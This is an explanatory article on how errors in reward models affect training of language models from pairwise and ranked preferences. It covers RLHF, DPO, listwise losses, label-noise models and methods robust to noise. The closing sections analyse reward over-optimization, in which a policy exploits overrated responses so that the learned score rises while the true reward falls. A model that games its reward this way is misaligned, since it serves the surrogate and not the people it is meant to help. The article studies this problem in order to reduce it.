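# How reward-model noise affects learning from pairs and rankings

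## What are reward models, and how do they label pairs and rankings?

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number predicting how strongly people would prefer that response. Developers use these scores late in a language model's training, when the model can already continue text plausibly. They still need to make its answers helpful, accurate and safe, which nobody has a formula for. In theory, every response has a true reward, which is its actual value to the people whose preferences count. Nobody can observe that value, so training uses the reward model's score as a surrogate reward.

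A reward model's scores are estimates and are sometimes wrong, and a language model trained on them can learn the errors too. How much harm the errors do depends partly on how the training procedure uses the scores. It can maximize them directly, or it can use them only to pick the better of two responses or to rank several, and then discard the numbers.

### Why developers train a reward model

The main reason for using a reward model is the cost of human judgments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted simulated robots and game-playing agents to learn behaviour that people can recognize but cannot easily specify. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn reward, can need thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to score all of it would be too expensive. The researchers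 instead asked contractors to compare pairs of clips one or two seconds long, fitted a reward function to the answers, and used that function to score everything else. A typical comparison took three to five seconds. Each experiment with human feedback used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and the feedback covered less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments.

Comparisons also suit people better than scoring answers or writing them. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give than numerical scores in some domains. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparing two answers from a language model is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to imitate.

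OpenAI used a reward model to reduce human labeling at a larger scale when it trained InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how contractors ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI trained a reward model on those rankings, then used it to supply the reward for reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters. OpenAI replaced its final layer so that it output a single number instead of predicting the next word.

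### From comparisons to scores

To turn comparisons into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two responses with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

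where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.731, and a lead of two points gives 0.881. Chess players know the idea from Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

Training then looks for the reward function that makes the observed comparisons most probable. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

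$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

A pair adds 0.313 to this loss if the preferred response scores one point higher than the other, and 1.313 if it scores one point lower. Training therefore adjusts the scores mostly in response to pairs that they currently order wrongly.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted preference, and that the constant can vary from prompt to prompt. If an answer to one prompt scores 3 and an answer to another scores 1, the scores alone are therefore no evidence about which answer is better. The InstructGPT developers had to choose a zero point by hand, and shifted the scores so that responses written by their contractors averaged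 zero.

The model allows for inconsistent judges, but only if they become more consistent as the gap between the two scores widens. At a gap of five points, the modeled chance that a judge prefers the lower-scoring option is about 0.7%. Christiano and colleagues thought this underestimated human error, because people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the answer, so they added a 10% chance that the judge answers at random.

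### The objective and its solution

With a reward model in hand, the next step is to change the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy. Simply maximizing the score is risky, because the policy may drift towards odd responses that the reward model overrates. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from a fixed reference policy, usually a copy of the model from before this stage:

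$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the new policy produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy favours responses that the reference rarely gives. The parameter $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

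This objective has an exact solution. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimizing the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi/(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta})\big)$. The denominator does not sum to one over all responses, but dividing it by its own sum $Z(x)$ makes it a proper probability distribution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

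The remaining quantity to minimize is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the minimizer.

The optimal policy reweights each response's probability under the reference policy by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Halving $\beta$ changes them to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

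Real prompts have too many possible responses for anyone to compute $Z(x)$, so developers approximate the solution by trial and error. Early systems usually used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses, looks up their rewards and updates the policy in small, bounded steps.

### DPO: the same objective as a loss on pairs

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reinforcement learning. They took the logarithm of the solution and solved for the reward:

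$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model ignores anything that is the same for both responses. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels it. What is left is a probability of preference written entirely in terms of the policy, and fitting that probability to labelled pairs gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

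$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(g(x,y_w) - g(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad g(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The quantity $g$ is the implicit score. It takes the place of the reward in the earlier loss, which is why the paper's subtitle describes a language model as secretly a reward model. When training starts from the reference policy, every implicit score is zero and the predicted preference for every pair is 0.5. Suppose training then doubles the probability of a preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. At $\beta = 0.1$, the paper's default, the implicit scores then differ by only 0.139 and the predicted preference rises to 0.535, and the loss continues to push the scores apart.

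Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight of $\sigma\big(g(x,y_l) - g(x,y_w)\big)$, so pairs that the policy orders wrongly get the largest updates. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a loss without this weight on summarization, the model degenerated into repeating single words.

DPO removes the separate reward model from the training loop, but someone or something still has to choose the preferred response in each pair. If a reward model chooses, its mistakes become wrong labels.

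### Rankings as successive choices

A judge who sees five responses can do more than pick a winner. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the judge picks the best response from the whole list, then the best of those that remain, and so on down. At each step the chance of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. For $K$ responses in the order $y_{(1)}, \dots, y_{(K)}$,

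$$P\big(y_{(1)} \succ \cdots \succ y_{(K)} \mid x\big) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_{(i)})}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x,\,y_{(j)})}}.$$

For example, if three responses A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of the rewards are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. The judge picks A first with probability 7.389/11.107 = 0.665, and then picks B over C with probability 2.718/3.718 = 0.731. Only C is left, so the correct order has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. The same arithmetic gives the probabilities of the other five orders.

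| Order | First choice | Second choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.665 | 0.731 | 0.486 |
| A, C, B | 0.665 | 0.269 | 0.179 |
| B, A, C | 0.245 | 0.881 | 0.216 |
| B, C, A | 0.245 | 0.119 | 0.029 |
| C, A, B | 0.090 | 0.731 | 0.066 |
| C, B, A | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0.024 |

The correct order is by far the likeliest, yet a judge who follows the model exactly produces it slightly less than half the time.

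With two responses the second choice is forced, and the formula shrinks to its first factor, $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$. That is the Bradley–Terry model again. The DPO substitution also carries over, because $Z(x)$ cancels at every step of the product. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, write the resulting listwise loss in terms of the same implicit scores:

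$$\ell_{\mathrm{PL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big[ \log \sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{g(x,\,y_{(j)})} - g(x,y_{(i)}) \Big].$$

For $K = 2$ this is exactly the DPO loss. For longer lists it adds up the evidence from $K-1$ genuine choices.

A judge can also give top-k feedback, ordering only the best $k$ responses and leaving the rest unsorted. The product then stops after $k$ factors, but the unsorted responses stay in every denominator because the judge passed over them at each choice. For instance, a top-2 ranking of five responses contains a choice from five and a choice from four, and carries no information about the order of the other three. With $k = 1$, the judge picks only the single best response, and the formula is what economists call the multinomial logit model. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) use this model to derive training losses for both single-best and top-k feedback.

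### Two routes into training

A surrogate reward can be used to train the policy in two ways. The older way is reinforcement learning, where the score itself is the reward. In each round of InstructGPT's training, the policy receives a customer's prompt and writes a response, and the round ends once the reward model scores it. The developers subtracted a KL penalty at every token to limit over-optimization, in which the surrogate reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

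The other route uses the reward model as a labeller. For each prompt, a language model writes $K$ responses, the reward model scores them, and a program sorts them by score. The sorted list becomes the training data for DPO or a related listwise method. In a typical pipeline, Tang and Feng sampled five responses to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 prompts. They scored the responses with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model, and shortened the rankings to the length each training method needed.

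Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, used the same prompts and either the same reward model or an earlier one from its family, but took the five responses from five language models of varying ability. They kept only rankings whose neighbouring scores were far enough apart. In both studies, the reward model labels the responses once, before training. Wu and colleagues also study an online version, in which the current policy generates new lists of responses during training and the reward model ranks them.

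Score errors affect reinforcement learning and labelling differently, because sorting discards the size of the gaps between scores. In reinforcement learning, a score that is two points too high distorts the reward even if the order of the responses stays correct. In labelling, the same error matters only if it moves a response past its neighbour. But a gap of 0.01 yields a label as firm as a gap of 5, so Haldar and colleagues' filter is a sensible precaution. The Plackett–Luce loss also assumes a judge who would sometimes order the same list differently, whereas sorting fixed scores gives the same order every time, so repeating the labelling would not average out the mistakes.

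### Three uses of a ranking

Tang and Feng distinguish three ways to train on a sorted list of five responses, not all of them listwise. The simplest trains on only the top and bottom responses, as a single pair. This discards the middle three, but the pair it keeps has the widest score gap and is usually the one noise is least likely to reverse.

A second treatment breaks the ranking into all the pairs it implies, ten for a list of five. In a test on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 opening fragments, scored them with a sentiment classifier that stood in for the true reward, and made six pairs from each group of four. The InstructGPT developers had done the same with human rankings of four to nine responses to train the reward model itself. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because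 pairs from one prompt are highly correlated and each response appeared in as many as eight of them. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one update stopped the overfitting. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that without averaging within each group, prompts with more responses would dominate the loss because they generate more pairs.

Training on all pairs can be slow. Tang and Feng took 11.5 hours to train a model with 8 billion parameters on the seven pairs that a top-2 ranking of five implies, compared with 1.5 hours on the top–bottom pair. Splitting a ranking into pairs also loses its joint structure, according to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from vision-language models. All the pairs are kept, but the training loss treats them as unrelated.

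In the example with rewards 2, 1 and 0, three independent Bradley–Terry comparisons all match the correct order with probability 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.471, a little below the Plackett–Luce probability. The comparisons also have a 0.127 probability of giving a circular result, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain.

The remaining option is to train on the ranking itself, using either the full ranking or only its top $k$ items, with a listwise loss. In Tang and Feng's setup, training on top-2 rankings took 3.5 hours, and the time hardly depended on $k$.

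Rankings should help for two reasons. A full order contains more information than any one pair drawn from it, and a listwise loss uses the joint probability of that order, while a sum over pairs uses an approximation that Haldar and colleagues describe as less efficient. Wrong scores might undo the gain, since each added position is another place where the reward model can put two responses in the wrong order. Tang and Feng suspect that longer rankings depend more on good data, but whether rankings are more fragile than pairs is still an open question.

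## What errors do reward models make?

A reward model can score a response wrongly in several ways. Random error varies unpredictably from one response to the next. Systematic error follows a feature of the response, such as its length, and pushes the score the same way wherever that feature appears. Both can grow on responses unlike the training data, so a reward model that does well on familiar answers may fail on new ones. In symbols,

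$$\hat r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(x,y) + e(x,y),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $r^*$ is the true reward, $b$ is the systematic error, or bias, and $e$ is a random error that averages zero.

The error $e$ is random in that it depends on which comparisons the reward model was trained on, even though a trained model gives the same response the same score every time. Training on a different sample would change $e$ but leave the bias $b$ roughly the same. Averaging the scores of several reward models trained on separate samples therefore reduces the random error but not the bias.

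### Where the errors come from

Some reward-model errors come from wrong labels in the model's training data. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, list fatigue, inattention and lack of expertise among the causes. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, add distraction and deliberate tampering. They also note that long responses demand more of the reader, which may raise the error rate. An annotator who tires while reading two long answers may wrongly pick either one, whereas a preference for length leads only to wrongly picking the longer one.

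Labels from a language model are cheaper than human labels but can have their own biases. Pan and colleagues mention judges that favour wordy answers with factual mistakes. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) compared human and language-model labels on data from Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from different models. A reward model trained on 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash did worse on held-out preferences than one trained on 45,000 human labels. Adding the Gemini labels to the human ones brought no improvement. Random mistakes tend to average out in a larger dataset, so systematic errors probably explain part of the difference.

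Even a small bias in the labels can have lasting effects. In a linear-regression example by Driss and colleagues, the training labels differ from the true values by $\delta$ on half of the possible inputs, and the fitted model then relies partly on irrelevant features. Further training on a small, fixed number of correct labels does not fully undo this. The remaining error stays above a constant times $\delta^2$, however many biased labels the model was first trained on. The proof assumes more features than training examples.

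Real disagreement between people can look like labelling error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun, points out that the standard model assumes all annotators share one reward function, although they differ in values, expertise and attention. Suppose 60% of people prefer a concise answer and 40% prefer a detailed one. The Bradley–Terry model fits this with a reward gap of 0.405 in favour of the concise answer, which is the wrong ranking for the other 40%. Collecting more labels would only make the estimate of the 60% more precise. Whether this counts as an error depends on whose preferences the true reward represents, and the survey treats that choice as an open problem.

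Too few comparisons cause random error even when judges label every pair honestly. The survey gives the standard result that, for large $n$, the errors in Bradley–Terry scores estimated from $n$ comparisons are approximately Gaussian and shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Halving them therefore takes four times as many comparisons. The choice of pairs matters too, because a comparison whose outcome is nearly certain provides little information. The information in a comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first response wins, so an even match provides about 38 times as much information as a pair with a reward gap of five points. The theory covers a fixed set of items that judges compare repeatedly, whereas a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared.

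A reward model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters can reproduce people's actual preferences. For example, a model that gives each response a single score cannot represent a circular preference, and the Bradley–Terry formula assigns very low probability to careless mistakes on easy pairs. With more data, a misspecified model approaches its best approximation of those preferences, but that approximation is still wrong.

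The last source of error is a change in the responses being scored. Driss and colleagues trained a reward model on 155,577 human comparisons from Arena and tested it on pairs from mathematics, science and coding. Its loss was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 it would get by giving every response the same score. Part of this high loss may come from a change of judges, since qualified annotators or automatic checkers had labelled the test pairs. A similar shift happens while a policy trains, because its responses gradually become less like the ones annotators compared.

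### Formal models of wrong labels

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) model these errors with two rules. The simpler rule reverses each label with the same probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the two responses are. This constant flip rate represents plain mislabelling.

The other rule represents uncertainty about close comparisons. If the better response leads by a true gap $g$, the label is correct with probability $\sigma(g/\omega)$, where $\omega$ sets the level of uncertainty. At $\omega = 1$ this is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives a wrong label 27% of the time at a gap of one point. Doubling $\omega$ raises that figure to 38%. The survey describes the same formula with a reliability parameter $\beta = 1/\omega$ for each annotator.

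Xu and colleagues consider it unrealistic for the chance of an error to ignore the content, so they let the flip probability vary from pair to pair. If $p$ is the probability that an undisturbed judge would give a certain label and $\varepsilon_{\tilde x}$ is the flip probability for that pair, the label appears in the data with probability

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon_{\tilde x})\,p + \varepsilon_{\tilde x}\,(1-p).$$

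With $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_{\tilde x} = 0.2$, this is 0.74. A logistic regression estimates $\varepsilon_{\tilde x}$ from the lengths of the responses, how predictable their text is to the language model, and the gap between their implicit scores. These features stay the same if the two responses swap places, so the regression can describe how difficult a pair is but not directional bias. For example, it can make flips more common when lengths differ, but it cannot make them favour the longer response.

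The true flip rate in public datasets is uncertain. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, which flags labels that a trained classifier rates as unlikely. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. For HH-RLHF, Im and Li cite work that estimates the noise at above 25%. A true rate of 48% would make the labels barely better than random, so the highest figures probably include real disagreement and mistakes by the classifier.

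For a reward model acting as labeller, a constant flip rate is the least realistic of these rules. It would reverse a pair with a wide gap as often as a near tie, and a program that compares two scores doesn't make mistakes through inattention. Im and Li's uncertainty rule is more realistic, because a small score error can reverse only a close pair. But it treats errors in different comparisons as independent, whereas the reward model scores each response once. A response with too high a score wins too many of its comparisons, so errors within a list tend to occur together. A realistic rule would make the flip probability depend on both the true gap between the two responses and any bias in their scores.

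### From a score error to a wrong label

A simple calculation connects the size of score errors to the flip rate. Take two responses whose true rewards differ by $g > 0$, and suppose the reward model adds an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ to each. The difference between their scores is

$$\hat r_1 - \hat r_2 = g + e_1 - e_2.$$

The variances of independent errors add up, so this difference is Gaussian with mean $g$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. The label is wrong when the difference falls below zero, which happens with probability

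$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{s\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than $z$. The table gives the result for $s\sqrt{2} = 1$, next to Im and Li's uncertainty rule with $\omega = 0.627$, which gives both curves the same slope at a gap of zero.

| True gap | Flip probability, Gaussian score error | Flip probability, uncertainty rule |
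|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 31% |
| 1 | 16% | 17% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.83% |

The two rules nearly agree on close pairs and differ mainly on wide ones. If half the pairs in a dataset had a gap of 0.5 and half had a gap of 3, Gaussian errors would reverse 15.5% of the labels, nearly all of them on the close pairs, where picking the wrong response does the least harm. A constant flip rate of 15.5% would reverse close and wide pairs equally often.

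Reward models may make more large scoring errors than a Gaussian distribution predicts. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a standard Bradley–Terry reward model on RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs a known better response with a worse one. The model ordered 433 pairs wrongly, scoring the worse response an average of 3.8 points higher. Some of these gaps were as large as 20 points, and the researchers describe the distribution as heavy-tailed.

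The formula also assumes that the errors on the two responses are unrelated. This assumption often fails when both responses answer the same prompt. If their errors have correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the difference becomes $s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. With $\rho = 0.5$, the flip probability at a gap of one point drops from 16% to 7.9%. In the extreme case, an error that raises both scores equally has no effect on the label.

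A shared bias does more harm when the two responses differ in the feature that triggers it. Writing $b_1$ and $b_2$ for the biases in the two scores, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{g + b_1 - b_2}{s\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

Suppose the better answer leads by one point in true reward, and a bias toward length adds 1.5 points to the longer answer's score. With $s\sqrt{2} = 1$, the label is wrong 69% of the time when the better answer is shorter and 0.6% of the time when it is longer. If both cases are equally common, 35% of labels are wrong, compared with 16% without the bias, and almost all of the wrong labels favour the longer answer.

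The usual remedies for random error do not help with these pairs. Averaging four reward models with independent random errors and the same length bias would halve the random error but raise the first error rate from 69% to 84%, because less random error would remain to offset the bias by chance. Dropping pairs with a small score gap, as Haldar and colleagues did, removes many random flips but can keep biased ones, since the bias can create a wide gap.

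### What corrupted labels do to a reward model

Afsharrad and colleagues also measured how wrong training labels affect the reward model itself. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset where people rate which of two responses is better and by how much, on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3 with zero for a tie. Their reward model learns thresholds that divide the difference between two scores into the seven levels. They trained it on clean labels and on versions of the dataset with 25% to 100% of the labels corrupted.

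One kind of corruption, called systematic shift, moves a label one level up or down with equal probability. The reward model ordered an average of 84.3% of RewardBench pairs correctly with clean labels and between 80.8% and 84.6% with shifted ones. Despite its name, this corruption is mostly random, because upward and downward moves balance out except at the ends of the scale. It also never reverses a preference, since a label of +1 can become a tie or +2 but not −1. The result shows that the reward model tolerates imprecise judgments of how much better a response is, but it is not evidence that the model would tolerate a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer responses.

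The other kind of corruption replaces a label with a random draw from the seven levels. This did more damage.

| Training labels | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.941 | 0.728 | 0.897 | 0.804 | 0.843 |
| 100% shifted | 0.955 | 0.693 | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.846 |
| 25% random | 0.930 | 0.678 | 0.885 | 0.722 | 0.804 |
| 50% random | 0.894 | 0.636 | 0.878 | 0.619 | 0.757 |
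| 75% random | 0.872 | 0.548 | 0.743 | 0.724 | 0.722 |
| 100% random | 0.542 | 0.441 | 0.480 | 0.668 | 0.532 |

The share of labels reversed is smaller than these percentages because a random draw reverses a real preference only three times in seven. Randomizing half the labels therefore reverses about 21% of them and turns another 7% into ties. With half the labels randomized, accuracy fell by 0.185 on Reasoning, 0.092 on Chat Hard, 0.047 on Chat and 0.019 on Safety. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences are clearer and therefore more robust to noise. When every label was random, average accuracy was close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

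According to the paper's main text, performance with 25% random labels matches the clean baseline. That holds on RM-Bench, where the averages were 0.655 and 0.654, but on RewardBench the average dropped from 0.843 to 0.804. The drop is hard to interpret because the results also vary irregularly. Shifting 75% of labels gave 0.808, while shifting all of them gave 0.846. The tables don't include the spread across repeated runs, so differences of about 0.04 may be chance. The decline with 50% or more random labels is much clearer.

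Using the graded labels also seemed to make the remaining errors less severe. With clean data, the ordinal model made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for the standard Bradley–Terry model. In those errors, it scored the worse response higher by an average of 0.5 points, compared with 3.8 for Bradley–Terry. Part of this smaller gap may reflect a change of scale, because the ordinal method penalizes large thresholds and so may compress the whole range of scores.

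### Training a reward model to ignore suspect labels

SelectiveRM, a training method from Pan and colleagues, leaves out labels that look wrong. It works with reward models that learn from a separate label for each response. Ordinary training fits every label, so if a fraction $\rho$ of them are wrong, that fraction of the training signal points towards the wrong answer.

SelectiveRM looks for labels that disagree with the model's predictions for similar responses. It first converts each prompt and response into a vector $z_i$ that represents its meaning. It then computes a cost for matching the label $r_i$ of one example to the predicted score $\hat r_j$ of another,

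$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j),$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the label and prediction disagree. A match is cheap when the two examples are close in meaning and the label agrees with the prediction. The method finds the cheapest set of matches that covers only a fraction $\kappa$ of the data, trains on those, and repeats the process as the predictions change. Labels that fit nothing nearby stay unmatched and have no influence. Pan and colleagues set $\kappa$ to one minus the noise rate that Cleanlab estimates.

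To test SelectiveRM, they converted the ratings in three datasets into high and low labels and reversed 20% of the training labels, leaving the test labels unchanged. They measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in the test labels that the predictions explain. The table compares SelectiveRM with ordinary training and with ILDE, the best of the other noise-handling methods they tried.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | ILDE | SelectiveRM |
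|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.087 | 0.275 | 0.308 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.395 | 0.456 | 0.461 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.642 | 0.752 | 0.772 |

SelectiveRM clearly beat ordinary training, though its lead over ILDE was small. Most of the gain came from filtering out examples. On HelpSteer, filtering alone reached an $R^2$ of 0.279, and adding the comparison of meanings raised it to 0.308. Filtering also mattered more than model size. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SelectiveRM with features from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 0.735, while ordinary training with the 72-billion-parameter version scored 0.686. Policies trained by reinforcement learning on SelectiveRM's reward models also did somewhat better on three safety tests.

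Pan and colleagues give no results without added noise, so it is unknown how much of the damage from noise SelectiveRM repairs. On HelpSteer, its $R^2$ fell from 0.376 with 5% of labels reversed to 0.308 with 20%, so filtering does not entirely remove the effect of noise. Pan and colleagues argue that real errors depend on the example, but they reversed labels at fixed rates, which made the test easier than the problem that motivates the method. Randomly reversed labels are easier to detect because similar examples usually have correct labels. A reward model with a length bias would mislabel similar responses in similar ways, so the wrong labels would agree with one another and SelectiveRM might discard the correct ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that noise that resembles a genuine pattern could make their method fail.

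Correcting a consistent bias requires evidence from outside the noisy data. Driss and colleagues use a small set of trusted comparisons, repeatedly adjusting the weight of each training example in whichever direction lowers the reward model's loss on that set. With 6,796 trusted comparisons from mathematics, science and coding, the loss on new pairs from those subjects fell from 0.663 to 0.557. Reweighting also made the Gemini labels useful, since the reweighted mixture of human and Gemini labels gave better results than the human labels alone.

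## How do reward errors change a policy trained by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning amplifies some reward errors and is barely affected by others. Training moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, so an error that makes a poor response look excellent can make a rare response common. An equally large error on a response that still scores badly may change almost nothing. The average size of a reward model's errors is therefore a poor guide to the harm they do. The harm depends more on which responses the reward model overrates, how strongly the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, and how long training lasts.

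### From a score error to a changed policy

The exact solution of the KL-regularized objective gives the effect of any error. Write the score as $\hat r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + e(x,y)$, where $e$ now stands for the whole error, systematic and random together. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that would be optimal under the true reward. Putting the score into the solution gives

$$\hat\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big((r^*(x,y)+e(x,y))/\beta\big)}{\hat Z(x)} = \pi^*(y\mid x)\;\frac{\exp\!\big(e(x,y)/\beta\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}\big[\exp\!\big(e(x,y')/\beta\big)\big]}.$$

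The error multiplies a response's optimal probability by $\exp(e/\beta)$, and the denominator rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. An error that is the same for every response therefore cancels out. If the reward model overrates one response by 0.5 and scores another correctly, the ratio of their probabilities is 1.65 times too large at $\beta = 1$ and 148 times too large at $\beta = 0.1$.

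The cost of the error also has an exact form. For any policy $\pi$, the objective with the true reward, $J(\pi)$, equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The optimal policy makes the second term zero, so training on the wrong scores loses

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big).$$

Kang (2026) derives the same expression, with $\eta = 1/\beta$, in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*. The loss includes any drop in true reward and any needless drift from the reference policy. When the errors are small compared with $\beta$, the loss is roughly the variance of $e$ under $\pi^*$ divided by $2\beta$, so doubling every error roughly quadruples it.

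Larger errors can do far more damage than you would expect from their average. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give any of 100 responses to a prompt. Ninety-nine have a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. The last has a true reward of −1, but the reward model gives it +2, so the mean error across the responses is only 0.03.

| | Probability of the overrated response | Average score | Average true reward | Loss in the true objective |
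|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1.0% | 0.02 | −0.01 | – |
| $\beta = 1$ | 6.9% | 0.14 | −0.07 | 0.14 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 35.5% | 0.71 | −0.36 | 0.85 |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 96.8% | 1.94 | −0.97 | 2.04 |

With correct scores, training would have cut the bad response's probability to 0.37% at $\beta = 1$ and 0.02% at $\beta = 0.25$.

Underrating a good response usually does less damage. If the last response instead has a true reward of +1 and a score of −2, the error is the same size but in the other direction. At $\beta = 0.25$ the best policy would give this response 35.5% of the time, but the trained policy almost never gives it. The loss is 0.11, compared with 2.04 for the overrated response, because the policy gives harmless answers instead.

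When there are very many possible responses, purely random errors unrelated to the true reward don't lower the policy's average true reward below that of $\pi^*$, because positive errors are as likely on bad responses as on good ones. But if the errors are Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, multiplying by $\exp(e/\beta)$ raises the average error of the policy's responses from zero to $s^2/\beta$. With $s = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy's average score is 2.5 points too high. The policy also moves further from the reference than it needs to, which increases its KL penalty by $s^2/(2\beta)$, or 1.25 here.

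This relatively mild result depends on the Gaussian distribution. If the errors are heavy-tailed enough, the policy concentrates on the responses with the largest errors and gains little true reward, because it has selected them almost entirely for their errors.

A larger $\beta$ limits all these effects, which is one reason the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives for the KL penalty. But it limits the effect of real differences in quality just as much. Raising $\beta$ from 0.25 to 1 reduces the advantage of a response that is truly one point better from a factor of 54.6 to 2.7.

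### Over-optimization

Down the table, the average score rises while the average true reward falls, a pattern called over-optimization. Developers usually keep $\beta$ fixed, but the policy starts at the reference and moves away from it gradually, so longer training has much the same effect as a smaller penalty.

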